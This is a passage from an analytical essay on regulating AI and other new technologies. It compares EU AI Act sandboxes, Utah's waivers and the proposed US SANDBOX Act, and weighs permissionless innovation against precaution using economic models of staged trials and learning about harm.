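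Firms can also test outside a sandbox under Article 60, a route closer to a drug trial. It covers uses that the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants. Since the July amendment, it has also covered AI in products such as medical devices. Member states may now permit tests of AI in vehicles and aircraft under their own frameworks.

The firm needs an approved plan that describes the test's places, people, period and monitoring (defined in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Measures in Support of Innovation*). RGPD's *Testing of high-risk AI systems in real world conditions* lists fairly demanding conditions. A test may last six months and be extended once, by up to six more. Qualified people must oversee it, and inspectors may arrive unannounced. If a serious incident occurs, the firm must report it and must either reduce the danger immediately or suspend or end the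 test. It must also have a procedure for recalling the system promptly.

Participants must give informed consent before the test. Mishcon de Reya's *Informed consent to participate in testing in real world conditions* explains that, under Article 61, the firm has to tell them about the nature and aims of the test and any inconvenience it may cause. They may leave at any time without giving a reason and ask the firm to delete their data. Police tests don't require consent where asking for it would defeat the test, but then neither the test nor its outcome may harm the people involved.

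Another condition is that people can effectively reverse or disregard the system's decisions. This would be awkward for AI prescribing, because a doctor can cancel a renewal before the pharmacy fills it but not after the patient has taken the tablets. A European test would probably need a delay or a human check after the system's decision and before the patient receives the medicine, and would then reveal less about how the system performs alone.

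Article 60 has weaknesses as a model for staged trials. If the authority doesn't reply within 30 days, the firm may treat the plan as approved, unless national law rules out approval by silence. The firm can get the extension by notifying the authority and explaining the need. The plan must state how many people the test involves and what sort. But the article doesn't require the firm to pass any gates before expanding the test, so the firm could test on all its participants from the first day.

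### The Commission's 2026 proposal

The AI Act does not help a firm whose obstacle lies in another area of law. On 9 September 2026, alongside its proposed European Innovation Act, the Commission proposed a Council Recommendation with common principles for regulatory sandboxes in general. Europalov, a Norwegian site on EU law, reports that the Commission describes the Recommendation as a reference framework for areas that EU legislation does not yet cover. The Commission's earlier *Ensuring EU legislation supports innovation* set out a plan for the Innovation Act to contain a standard legal definition of sandboxes and their basic principles.

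A recommendation does not bind member states, so it would not give national regulators any new power to relax rules. Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, nevertheless calls the proposal a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. National tests could lead to simpler regulation by showing which rules are unnecessary, but only if they collect evidence about the rules as well as the products.

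### Utah's mitigation agreements

In the United States, Utah relies on waivers. A 2024 law created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can grant a company up to two years of "regulatory mitigation" through a written agreement. This can be an exemption from state rules, a cap on fines, or time to correct a violation before any penalty. A cap on fines or time to correct a violation leaves the rule in force, so the office can be lenient about honest mistakes without legalising everything the rule forbids.

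The form is flexible, since each agreement can have its own phases, exclusions and reporting duties, but the quality of the trial then depends on what the office negotiates. A state can also waive only its own rules. As the Future of Privacy Forum points out, a company with a Utah waiver remains exposed to federal law and the laws of other states.

### The proposed SANDBOX Act

Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill in September 2025 that would create federal waivers. Under the U.S. Senate's *SANDBOX Act* (2025), a company could ask to test an AI product, or provide it to consumers temporarily, without complying with particular federal rules. The director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy would run the program and could also propose waivers without waiting for a company to apply.

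The bill covers the rules and guidance of almost any federal agency, including rules that Congress ordered an agency to write, but it does not allow the director to waive an Act of Congress. The agency responsible for a rule would have 90 days to decide on a waiver, which could be extended once by 30 days, and the director could treat silence as consent. If the agency refused, the company could appeal to the director, who could approve the waiver after finding that the appeal sufficiently addressed the agency's concerns.

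A waiver would last two years and could be renewed up to four times, for two years each time, up to a total of ten years. The director would have to grant a renewal unless the company had broken its agreement, or relevant information or circumstances had materially changed. If consumers were harmed, the company would have to report it within 72 hours. It would also have to file reports near the start, middle and end of the first term. Consumers would keep their existing rights to sue.

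Cruz argues that old rules obstruct useful AI and that the bill keeps developers accountable. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz: AI Policy Should Harness the Power of American Ingenuity*, he says that a sandbox is "NOT a free pass" and that conduct which is illegal without AI will remain illegal with it. This is true of negligence, contract and the many other laws that a waiver would not affect, but it is hard to reconcile with the waiver itself, which protects a company from civil and criminal enforcement of the waived rule.

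A better argument for the bill's deadlines and appeals is that an agency left to itself may delay a good application for years, because officials probably have more to fear from mistaken approval than from mistaken prohibition. A deadline forces the agency to give reasons, and an appeal lets someone with a different interest review them.

Critics think the bill goes much too far the other way. In September 2026 Nicole Alvarez and Adam Conner argued in the Center for American Progress' *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse* that it creates "an unprecedented mechanism for broad federal deregulation". Goodwin, in *The Rise of OIRA 2.0*, writes that the White House could give "nearly limitless exemptions" to individual businesses with little oversight. "Nearly limitless" is an exaggeration, because the bill would leave statutes and consumer lawsuits in place, but the charge of broad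 deregulation has support in the bill's text.

Under the bill, the director would send Congress a yearly list of rules to amend or repeal because companies with waivers had operated safely without them. Congress could fast-track the changes, with two hours of debate on final passage. This would be sensible if the waivers produced good evidence, but the evidence would come largely from the companies' own reports, and the director could also recommend repealing a rule "for any reason". The bill's stated purposes are new products, economic opportunities, jobs and innovation, not finding out which rules protect people.

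### Telling a trial from an exemption

The schemes differ most in what they limit and in who can stop a test that is going badly.

| | Relief from rules | Limits | Required stages | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU sandbox** | No AI Act fines for firms that follow the plan and guidance in good faith | Those in the agreed plan | None | The authority, if it finds no effective way to reduce a significant risk |
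| **EU test outside a sandbox** | None | Six months, plus up to six more; people and places in the plan | None | The firm must suspend or end the test if it can't quickly reduce the danger after a serious incident |
| **Utah's Doctronic agreement** | State rules | Certain renewals only; state law allows up to two years of relief | Three phases | The state may require changes |
| **Proposed SANDBOX Act** | Federal agency rules | Two years, renewable up to ten; no set number of users | None | The director, if the firm breaks its agreement and doesn't correct the breach |

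A trial differs from a plain exemption mainly in what happens after a bad result. In a trial, poor results keep the technology at its present scale or end its use, and someone other than the company can insist on this. With a plain exemption, the company carries on until the permission runs out. Relief from rules does not by itself make a scheme a plain exemption, since some trials would be illegal without it. Neither does approval by silence, which the European law also allows.

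By this standard the SANDBOX Act mostly creates exemptions. The text refers to testing "on a limited basis" but sets no maximum number of users and requires no gates. A company could discover that its product was injuring people, report every injury within 72 hours and keep its waiver for the rest of the two years, provided it had not broken its agreement.

An agency could turn such a waiver into a trial by insisting that the agreement include a cap and a stopping rule, because ignoring them would then be grounds for revocation. But the bill ties the agreement's safety terms to the risks the agency describes in its written decision, and an agency that missed the deadline would not have described any.

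## The case for permitting first and correcting later

Many advocates of light regulation think new technology should be lawful from the start, without a waiver, and that anyone who wants a restriction should have to justify it. A company could then launch an AI prescribing system without negotiating an agreement with the state, and would answer for its mistakes afterwards.

### Three versions of the position

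Thierer (2016), in *Permissionless Innovation*, argues that governments should permit experiments with new technologies and business models by default, and that anyone who wants to prevent an experiment should carry the burden of proof. This reverses the Wingspread statement. Thierer allows exceptions for harms that are highly probable, physical, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic, and accepts that governments restrict the possession of uranium and bazookas. Reason's *Beyond Permissionless Innovation* gives a milder example, in which regulators might restrict drones flying just above airport runways but leave most other commercial drones alone.

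The philosopher Max More drafted the proactionary principle in 2004 as an alternative to the precautionary principle. More belongs to the transhumanist movement, which hopes to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing. The revised text, *The Proactionary Principle* (2005), puts the burden of proof on those who propose restrictions, but it mostly describes how officials should decide. They would compare all reasonable options, including doing nothing, and estimate what people would lose without the technology. They would treat natural and technological risks alike, so a stroke after a prescription ran out would count as much as one after a machine chose the wrong drug. Any restriction would have to be proportionate to the likely harm, and officials would set a condition that would trigger a later review.

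The innovation principle has a modest European version and a stronger American one. The European industry forum's version only adds an assessment to lawmaking and doesn't make any technology lawful. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, argues that most innovations are beneficial and pose modest, reversible risks. In *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), it therefore proposes limiting new regulation to cases where the potential harm is more than minor and markets, lawsuits and existing laws probably won't control it.

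Kaivanto calls ITIF's version a mirror image of the strictest precaution. That seems too harsh, because ITIF accepts precaution for nuclear power and safety rules for driverless cars. The three principles differ most from the European approach when there is little evidence either way. Thierer, More and ITIF would then allow the technology, whereas a lawmaker who had done the European assessment could still ban it.

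### Alarms that came to nothing

Supporters often point to past fears that they consider exaggerated. ITIF recalls campaigns to ban cars from towns in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, and a New Jersey town that in 1982 banned people from wearing a Walkman while crossing the street. In 2005 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned that radio chips would turn American passports into "terrorist beacons". The passports now contain the chips, and ITIF says the feared tracking never happened. Other problems were easy to fix. When people objected to Google Street View, Google blurred number plates and lowered its cameras.

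Cars are an odd example, since crashes kill more than a million people a year worldwide, though few people would now want cars banned. The passport example is also less clear. After the objections, the State Department added shielding to the cover and a lock on the chip's data, so the warning may have helped prevent the harm.

Researchers disagree about how common false alarms are. *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007) found that only four of 88 supposed false alarms were clear examples. *Regulatory False Positives* (Cox, 2007) objected that the earlier paper used questionable criteria to classify very uncertain risks as real.

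Even an agreed count of false alarms would not show whether permitting first is the better policy, because a few harmful technologies can outweigh many good ones. Suppose one new technology in twenty is harmful. By the earlier formula, allowing all of them does more good than harm only if the average harmful technology's damage is less than 19 times the average good one's benefit. If people always stopped a harmful technology after a tenth of the damage it would otherwise do, the limit on that full damage would rise to 190 times the benefit. The result therefore depends heavily on the speed of correction, which a count of false alarms does not measure.

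### Uses that nobody foresaw

A regulator deciding whether to approve a technology has to judge its benefits as well as its risks, but its best uses may not have occurred to anyone yet. Thierer notes that many online services began when people found new uses for existing data. An official reviewing the original data collection could have listed the threats to privacy, but probably would not have foreseen the traffic maps, translation tools and fraud detection that such data now supports.

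An official assessing a new technology would miss some of its benefits, which is a good reason to distrust an early estimate of them. But the official would also miss some harms, as happened with chlorofluorocarbons, so ignorance alone does not favour permission.

Risks are harder to predict for AI models that people can use for almost anything. *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, recommends regulating specific applications case by case instead of writing one set of rules for the models. A health regulator would then review a prescribing system without having to predict everything else the underlying model might do.

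### Approval and established firms

A $5 million safety study is a nuisance to a company with billions in sales, but it could bankrupt a start-up. Established firms also know the officials and can lobby them to keep rivals out. Thierer quotes the congressman Jim Cooper, "The future has no lobbyists," and cites the taxi commissions that tried to stop Uber and Lyft.

Some evidence for this comes from American medical devices. The FDA generally requires clinical evidence before a company can sell a Class III device. For most Class II devices, the company has to show that the product is similar to one already on sale, and most Class I devices need no prior review. Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, compared established types of device that the FDA had moved into a less strict class with types it had not moved. In the types it had moved, innovation increased, especially among smaller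 and less experienced firms, and more companies entered the market.

The health economist Fiedler writes in *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"* that moving from Class III to Class II added about 15 patents a year to a base of 8, and 2.3 new devices a year to a base of 0.5, with roughly 30% of the new devices coming from new entrants.

Rogers found no increase in severe adverse events. These events fell among mature technologies and where firms faced greater liability, which suggests that the threat of lawsuits can partly replace review before sale. Fiedler calls the adverse-event results for the move out of Class III mixed and somewhat noisy, so they are weaker evidence than the results for innovation.

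This study is more persuasive than a list of failed alarms because it has a comparison group. But it covers types of device that doctors already knew well, and Rogers finds the case for regulation before sale compelling for high-risk, radical technologies. The study therefore supports relaxing the rules once people have experience with a technology, as staged trials are meant to do.

### Correction by courts, recalls and competitors

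Suppose an AI system renews a blood thinner for a patient with a stomach ulcer, and the patient bleeds. The hospital records the injury, and the patient sues. The patient's lawyers obtain the AI company's error logs, and the company's insurer raises its premium. A competitor advertises a lower error rate. The company corrects the software for every user overnight, which a drug maker could not do with pills. They are all acting on facts that did not exist before the launch. The economist Joshua Gans has built a formal model of learning by use.

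More also prefers the common law to precaution because it makes people pay for the injuries they cause, in proportion to how foreseeable the risk was. More compares a precautionary ban to a preliminary injunction, a court order that stops an activity before trial, except that no court is involved and nobody takes responsibility for the harm the ban does.

ITIF would scale penalties to the operator's negligence and the severity of the injury, with little or no penalty if nobody was hurt. It would hold the business using an AI system responsible instead of the developer, because that business decides how to use it. This works well when a clinic ignores a warning about a prescribing system, but less well when the fault is in a model that the clinic cannot inspect or repair.

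### The early commercial internet

Supporters' favourite example is the American internet of the 1990s. Its forerunner, ARPAnet, was a government network, and Thierer quotes a 1982 handbook in which the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told students that using it to send email for profit was "both anti-social and illegal". The government opened the internet to business in the early 1990s and then imposed few new controls. Section 230, part of a 1996 law, protected websites from most liability for what their users posted. In 1997 the Clinton administration published a framework for electronic commerce under which the private sector would lead. Founders went on to launch search engines, online shops and social networks without needing a regulator's approval.

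The example shows that a restriction can do great harm without anyone noticing. People in 1985 could not miss search engines because they had never had them, so no obvious group of victims could demand a change. It also shows that a new technology can spread through a whole economy without prior approval and bring enormous benefits.

It is weaker evidence about technologies whose dangers are unknown. The ban on commercial use was meant to reserve a public network for government business, not to prevent harm. Academics, engineers and officials had also been using the network and its successors for about twenty years before the public arrived, which was closer to a long period of limited use than to the launch of something untried.

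The government also intervened more than the story suggests. In *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations*, Kraus (2026) points to the antitrust case against Microsoft and laws on digital copyright and children's privacy. ITIF blames heavier regulation for Europe's weaker technology industry, but Kraus replies that most of the major European rules came after American companies had become dominant. European firms also faced many languages and national legal systems.

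The internet is an especially awkward example of correction after release because Section 230 blocked many of the lawsuits that are supposed to replace prior approval. Thierer thinks today's internet would probably not exist without Section 230, and may be right. The internet's success is therefore partly evidence for limiting liability, whereas More's argument depends on liability.

Some possible harms also appeared much later. Kraus cites a 2024 survey of American teenagers in which 56% of social media users said it hurt their sleep and 5% said it helped. These answers do not prove that social media harmed their sleep. If it did, correcting the problem now would mean changing services that many teenagers have organised their friendships around, which is the kind of entrenchment Collingridge described.

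### Four conditions for correction after release

Permitting first works best when people notice a harm quickly, can trace it to its cause and can repair it, and when whoever caused it can afford to pay. A billing error in an app usually meets all four conditions. Harms that are delayed, spread thinly across many people or shared by everyone often fail at least one.

When harm takes years to appear, use can grow before anyone has a reason to stop. Suppose the number of users doubles every year and an illness takes five years to appear. By the time the first users fall ill, there are 32 times as many users, and many of the newer ones may already have been harmed. Mesothelioma could appear several decades after exposure to asbestos.

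A harm spread thinly across many people may be visible only in statistics. Lead in petrol, one of the European Environment Agency's case studies, slightly reduced the intelligence of many children, but a parent could not have seen the effect in one child or traced it to one oil company. Similarly, if a product raises the rate of a common disease from 100 to 120 cases per 100,000 people, researchers can attribute 20 of those 120 cases to the product without knowing which 20. A court that requires each patient to prove the cause may compensate none of them.

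A single company may be unable to repair harm to something everyone shares. No refrigerator maker could restore the ozone layer, so governments had to negotiate a worldwide phase-out of the chemicals that were depleting it.

Thierer's exception for irreversible catastrophes seems designed for such cases, but its other criteria exclude many of them. Thierer argues that precaution generally makes no sense for distant or highly improbable harms. In 1900, mesothelioma would have been too distant to qualify, and a one in ten thousand risk of ruin would be too improbable. A supporter could fairly object that anyone can imagine a distant catastrophe, so a wider exception could justify restricting almost any technology. But later correction is least reliable when a harm is slow to appear, so it would make more sense to demand good evidence of a delayed harm than to exclude it for being delayed.

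Liability also deters a company less when it has little money. If a firm with $10 million in assets takes a 1% risk of causing $1 billion in damage, the expected damage is $10 million. The firm can lose no more than its assets, so its expected payment is only $100,000. Compulsory insurance can close some of this gap if an insurer will cover the risk. Liability has other limits that apply even when the defendant is rich.

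AI prescribing meets the conditions fairly well when the harm is a dangerous drug interaction, which may put a patient in hospital within days and leave a record, though money cannot undo a death. It meets them badly when the harm is a town gradually losing its doctors, because people might not notice for years and no single company would owe them damages.

### Sandboxes as a second best

A firm must still ask permission to enter a sandbox, and the rule it escapes still binds everyone else. Knight and Mitchell warn in *The Sandbox Paradox* that this can privilege the chosen firms over similar competitors. The financial technology sandboxes in Britain, Australia, Arizona and Utah all require a product to be innovative, which regulators may be poorly equipped to judge. A company with a better version of an existing idea could be turned away.

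Admission to a sandbox may also be valuable. The British regulator reported that at least 40% of firms that completed testing in its first group received investment during or after their tests, although promising firms might have attracted investors anyway. A sandbox does little for the wider market if few companies use it. According to the National Taxpayers Union's *Rethinking the SANDBOX Act* (2025), at least ten American states created sandboxes for financial technology, and most struggled to attract applicants.

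Australia's original scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2020, came closer to permission by default. A firm that met the published criteria could notify the regulator and then test certain products without a licence or approval. Knight and Mitchell cite a description of this as a "class waiver", because the exemption covered every firm that qualified.

Others accept sandboxes because the rules that block new products already exist and are hard to repeal. *The Cruz AI Policy Framework & SANDBOX Act*, from the R Street Institute, the think tank where Thierer now works, backs Cruz's bill as a way around outdated regulation. It cites a 2017 Deloitte survey finding that 68% of federal regulations had never been updated. The Regulatory Review's *How Congress Can Rescue AI Innovation from a 50-State Maze* (2025) defends sandboxes as a formal version of the trial and error that America has usually used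 to govern new technologies.

The libertarian Cato Institute's *AI sandbox* supports the idea as a "deregulatory onramp" but has reservations about the bill because presidents could use it to give favoured firms up to ten years of special treatment, and could issue waivers instead of formally repealing rules. Competitors without a waiver would still have to obey rules that the government no longer thought worth enforcing against the favoured firms.

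## Whether waiting or use teaches more

Regulators can learn about a new technology's risks under a ban or after an early launch. Research during a ban may reveal dangers before the technology reaches many people, while use after a launch may expose problems that no laboratory would have found. Economists have modelled both kinds of learning and reached opposite policy conclusions, mostly because they make different assumptions about where the evidence comes from.

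### The value of keeping a choice open

Two papers published in 1974 analysed the value of waiting for information before making an irreversible decision. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher asked when to develop a natural area that cannot be restored afterwards and whose future value is uncertain. The French economist Claude Henry published a similar analysis.

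Suppose a government can dam a wild valley now or in ten years. Building now brings 10 units of benefit in the first decade. In the second decade, the dam has a 60% chance of bringing another 100 units and a 40% chance of losing 80 because the valley turns out to be worth more wild. The expected value of building now is 10 + 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 80, or 38. If the government waits, finds out which case it is in and builds only if the dam would bring a gain, the expected value is 0.6 × 100, or 60. If it waited and learned nothing, the expected value would be only 28, so the information is worth 32 units.

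The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, calls this quasi-option value, the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It is a reason to wait, but other reasons can outweigh it. If the dam brought 40 units in the first decade instead of 10, building now would be worth 68 and waiting would still be worth 60. The OECD also points out that policies can have irreversible costs, for example when firms must buy equipment that has only one use. Delaying such a policy can be valuable for the same reason.

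The example assumes that the information arrives while the government waits. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, call this independent learning. Under dependent learning, development produces the information. An oil company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out how much oil lies off the California coast, which strengthens the case for some drilling. But biologists can study a forest's medicinal plants without anyone felling the trees. Fisher and Hanemann thought that most environmental decisions were more like the forest example. Economists have since reopened the question for AI.

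### A danger that time reveals

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a technology that could spread through the whole economy. Each sector uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to have very harmful uses, which the paper calls a disaster. At any time, people believe with probability *μ* that a disaster is coming. If one is coming, it arrives at a rate of *λ* a year. When it arrives, each sector already using the new technology has a probability *η* of being unable to switch back, in which case it suffers the damage forever.

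Each year without a disaster lowers *μ*, the probability that one is coming. Acemoglu and Lensman start *μ* at 20% and set *λ* at 0.05, so a disaster that is coming takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without one, *μ* has fallen to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%.

In slightly simplified notation, a sector should switch to the new technology when

*N* − *O* > *μλη* × [*O*/(*r* − *g*) + (*D* − *N*)/(*r* − *G*)]

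The left side is the gain from switching this year, where *N* is the sector's yearly output with the new technology and *O* is its output with the old one. The right side is the expected loss. The product *μλη* is roughly the chance that a disaster strikes this year and leaves the sector stuck. The brackets contain the loss from being stuck, which has two parts. The first, *O*/(*r* − *g*), is the present value of the old technology's output, which the sector has lost for good, where *r* is the discount rate and *g* is the old technology's growth rate. The second is the present value of the yearly damage *D* minus the output *N* that the new technology still produces. Both *D* and *N* grow at the new technology's rate, *G*, because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable technology does more harm when people misuse it. For example, better AI might write more persuasive disinformation.

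Their numerical example has a discount rate of 4%, growth of 2% with the old technology and 2.6% with the new one, and an even chance of getting stuck. After 30 years without a disaster, the new technology produces about 20% more than the old one, and the chance of a disaster this year that leaves a given sector stuck is about 0.13%. Take the old technology's yearly output as one unit. In a sector where the damage would be twice the new technology's output, getting stuck would mean losing about 136 units, so the expected loss is 0.18. This is slightly less than the gain of 0.20, so the sector should switch. If the damage would be three times output, the expected loss is 0.29 and the sector should wait.

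Adoption is therefore gradual, because the sectors with the least to lose switch first and others follow as *μ* falls. But each sector switches all at once, and use in the early sectors provides no information for the later ones, so the process is closer to a series of bans that expire at different times than to a staged trial. The delay comes entirely from irreversibility. If every sector could always switch back, *η* would be zero, and each sector should switch as soon as the new technology was better.

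Acemoglu and Lensman's most surprising result is that a technology that improves faster may deserve slower adoption. They compare growth of 2.6% with growth of 3.8%. Their formula gives these shares of the economy using the new technology, provided no disaster has happened:

| Years without a disaster | Probability that one is coming | Best share of sectors, 2.6% growth | Best share of sectors, 3.8% growth |
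|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | 0% | Under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

The faster technology starts earlier, around year 9 instead of year 18, because it is soon much better than the old one. It then spreads more slowly, reaching the last sector around year 59 instead of year 43, because the formula divides permanent damage by *r* − *G*, which shrinks as growth rises. At 2.6% growth, permanent damage has a present value of about 71 times its first-year cost, and at 3.8% about 500 times. A few years' delay loses little compared with the benefits, which also keep growing.

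This result depends heavily on the damage lasting forever. If the damage stopped after 20 years, those multiples would be about 17 and 20, and most of the penalty for faster growth would disappear. The result also requires the damage to exceed the technology's whole output. Acemoglu and Lensman find that when the damage is smaller, faster growth justifies more adoption.

The dates in the example are only as reliable as its inputs. Acemoglu and Lensman set the starting probability at 20%, double the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, because they also wanted to cover lesser harms. They also assume that the two technologies start at equal quality, so switching in the early years gains little. By their formula, a technology that began more than 25% better than the old one would be worth adopting immediately in the least dangerous sectors. If a coming disaster took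 5 years on average to arrive instead of 20, adoption at 2.6% growth would run from about year 13 to year 21, because a few years without a disaster would be much stronger evidence of safety.

The model supports regulation because firms bear only part of the damage and so adopt too early. They may also adopt in the wrong order. AI-written disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media company, which would then be among the first to use it. Acemoglu and Lensman show that barring the technology from the most dangerous sectors until a set date, while letting the others use it freely, can help.

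All of this depends on the assumption that news of a disaster arrives at the same rate whether everyone uses the technology or nobody does. Acemoglu and Lensman defend the assumption by saying that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. They accept that early use might also speed up learning, which could justify experiments in a few sectors.

### A danger that only use reveals

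Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, assumes the opposite, that use reveals harm. In the first of the model's two periods, a regulator allows some share *x* of full use. If the technology is harmful, the chance of discovering this by the end of the period is also *x*. A tenth of full use would reveal the harm one time in ten, and full use would reveal it for certain. A harmless technology never causes a false alarm, so finding no harm is evidence of safety, and the evidence is stronger when more people have used the technology.

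Suppose full use brings a benefit *b* of 1 in each period and, if the technology is harmful, damage *d* of 4. The regulator weights the second period by 0.9. Without learning, it would allow the technology if the probability of harm, *μ*, was below 1/4.

If people can stop using the technology, the chance to learn from its use makes the regulator more willing to allow it. Full use in the first period has an expected value of 1 − 4*μ*. If the technology is harmful, the regulator finds out and withdraws it. If it is harmless, it stays in use and brings another 0.9. The total expected value is 1 − 4*μ* + 0.9(1 − *μ*), or 1.9 − 4.9*μ*, which is positive when *μ* is below about 0.39. In general, the cut-off is (1 + 0.9)*b*/(*d* + 0.9*b*).

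At a 35% probability of harm, for example, the regulator expects to lose 0.4 in the first period and gain 0.585 in the second, so full use is worth 0.185. Half use would be worth −0.09 because, although it halves the first-period loss, it leaves half of the harmful technologies undetected, and these then go into general use. When use is reversible, the best choice in this model is always full use or none.

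The answer changes if people cannot stop. Suppose that whatever share the regulator allows in the first period has to continue in the second, even if the technology proves harmful. The expected value of allowing a share *x* is then

(*x* + 0.9)(*b* − *μd*) + 0.9*μ*(*d* − *b*)*x*(1 − *x*)

or, with the numbers above, (*x* + 0.9)(1 − 4*μ*) + 2.7*μx*(1 − *x*). The first part is the expected value of allowing *x* now and full use later without learning anything. The second part is the value of learning. The regulator discovers harm with probability *μx*, and can then spare the 1 − *x* of potential use that has not yet begun. It needs some use to discover the harm and some non-use to protect, so this part is largest when *x* is one half.

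The expression is highest at *x* = 1/2 + (1 − 4*μ*)/(5.4*μ*). This gives full use when *μ* is below about 0.15 and a smaller share above that. At about 0.29 the value of even the best trial falls to zero, and beyond that the regulator should allow no use. The best share is still about 41% just before this cut-off and then drops straight to zero, because a much smaller trial would discover too little to justify running it.

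| Probability of harm | Best share if use is reversible | Expected value | Best share if use is irreversible | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 1.41 | 100% | 1.14 |
| 20% | 100% | 0.92 | 69% | 0.43 |
| 25% | 100% | 0.68 | 50% | 0.17 |
| 28% | 100% | 0.53 | 42% | 0.03 |
| 35% | 100% | 0.19 | 0% | 0 |
| 45% | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0 |

In this model, a partial trial is best only when people cannot undo the technology's use. This conflicts with a common argument for staged trials, that they are attractive because they are easy to stop. It also conflicts with treating learning by use as a general argument for speed. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary from Economic Policy, the journal that published the paper, concludes that there is "no reason to delay" if only real-world use can reveal the harms. But when use is irreversible and the probability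 of harm is 20%, a regulator who could learn nothing would allow full use, while one who could learn should allow only 69%. Learning speeds up adoption only for a more pessimistic regulator, such as one who puts the probability of harm at 28% and would allow 42% use instead of banning the technology.

*The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024), a newspaper-style article for general readers, proposes small-scale experiments instead of a pause in AI development. It says the consequences of AI are likely to be hard to reverse, so the proposal fits the model's irreversible case. If the consequences were reversible, the model would support a full launch.

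Gans also considers the case where a laboratory can reveal the harm. Reversible use then has no extra value as a source of information, and irreversible use becomes less attractive, much as Acemoglu and Lensman found. Gans thinks laboratory results carry over well when the process under study works the same way outside, as with many drugs and building materials, but badly when people change their behaviour in response to the technology. For example, a short study might find a new social media algorithm harmless and miss its effects once everybody's friends are using it.

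Preparing for harm can partly replace learning about it. If better defences halved the damage in the example from 4 to 2, the cut-off for reversible use would rise from 0.39 to about 0.66, and the regulator would gain less from discovering the harm. Countries can also learn from each other's use, which tempts each to let another go first. Gans notes that this usually leads to too little learning overall.

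### When a small group is enough

Gans prefers full use or none because he assumes that learning is proportional to use, so the second half of the population teaches as much as the first. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) assume instead that the first users teach the most. In their model, each additional tester adds less than the one before to the chance of getting useful information, and beyond a certain number of testers the chance is 100%.

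This makes partial trials attractive even when use is reversible. In the example with a 35% probability of harm, a trial on a tenth of the population that was certain to reveal any harm would cut the expected loss in the first period from 0.4 to 0.04, while the second period would still be worth 0.585. The trial would be worth 0.545 in total, compared with 0.185 for a full launch. It would be worth running even at a 45% probability of harm, where both versions of Gans's model lead to a ban. At 20%, however, a full launch is better, because the trial would keep a probably good technology from nine-tenths of the population for one period.

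Fisher and Hanemann wrote that the case for some development depends on whether development is the only source of the information, and on how much development is needed to get it. How much is needed is partly a statistical question, since detecting rare harms requires large trials.

Guerreiro and colleagues also explain why a regulator might insist on a trial instead of relying on liability. A developer that has to pay for all the damage will make the right choice only if its estimate of the risk is sound. Suppose a product would earn its developer 1 unit and cause damage of 4 if harmful, and the regulator puts the probability of harm at 30%. The expected damage is 1.2, which is more than the gain, so the regulator would not allow release without a trial. A developer that believes the probability is 5% expects to pay only 0.2 and would release the product. Taxing the developer according to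 its stated beliefs doesn't help, because it can misstate them. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore propose that the regulator either allow release or require a trial, and after a trial decide between release and withdrawal.

These models leave out another reason to start small. Under the Collingridge dilemma, use becomes harder to reverse as it spreads, but Gans treats use as either reversible or irreversible, and Acemoglu and Lensman give each sector a fixed chance of getting stuck with the technology. Suppose people in Gans's model could reverse use by half the population but not use by everyone. At a 25% probability of harm, half use would be worth 0.34, while a full launch and a ban would each be worth nothing. A state could probably withdraw an AI prescribing system from 1% of its patients much more easily than from all of them.

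Some information is also specific to the place where a technology is used. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models a firm that can deploy AI at once, run a pilot or wait. The firm can see how quickly AI improves by waiting, but it has to run a pilot to learn how to use AI in its own organisation. Although the model includes the firm's profits and leaves out harm to the public, regulators face a similar difficulty. A rural clinic could read about a successful prescribing trial in a city hospital and still not know whether its own patient records were complete enough.

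### Caps and speed limits

The regulator in these models sees the evidence as soon as anyone does. In practice, a developer often learns first and has reasons to keep quiet. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, study a regulator who doesn't know what a firm has learned, how quickly it learns, or whether it can learn anything useful. The firm decides how far to take a technology, such as how large an AI model to train or how many customers to serve. It can't go back, and at any level of confidence it wants to go further than the regulator does.

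Koh and Sanguanmoo look for a "robust" policy, the one whose worst result, across all the ways the firm might learn, is better than the worst result of any other policy. It may do less well on average than a policy designed for a particular kind of learning, but a regulator needs to know much less to use it.

One such policy combines a fixed fee with a hard cap. The firm pays the fee to take part and can then go as far as the cap at no further charge, so the fee does not affect its decision about when to stop. A firm that discovers bad news will stop when stopping is in its own interest, and by then the more cautious regulator would also want it to stop.

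The cap deals with cases where a firm is hopeful enough to continue but a regulator who knows the same facts would stop. Suppose a technology would bring both the firm and society 10 units if it is safe. If it is harmful, society loses 90 but the firm loses only 5, perhaps because bankruptcy would limit its losses. The firm will continue as long as the probability of harm is below 67%, while society should continue only if it is below 10%. If the probability is 30%, the regulator needs to stop the firm even though the firm's belief is honest and reasonable.

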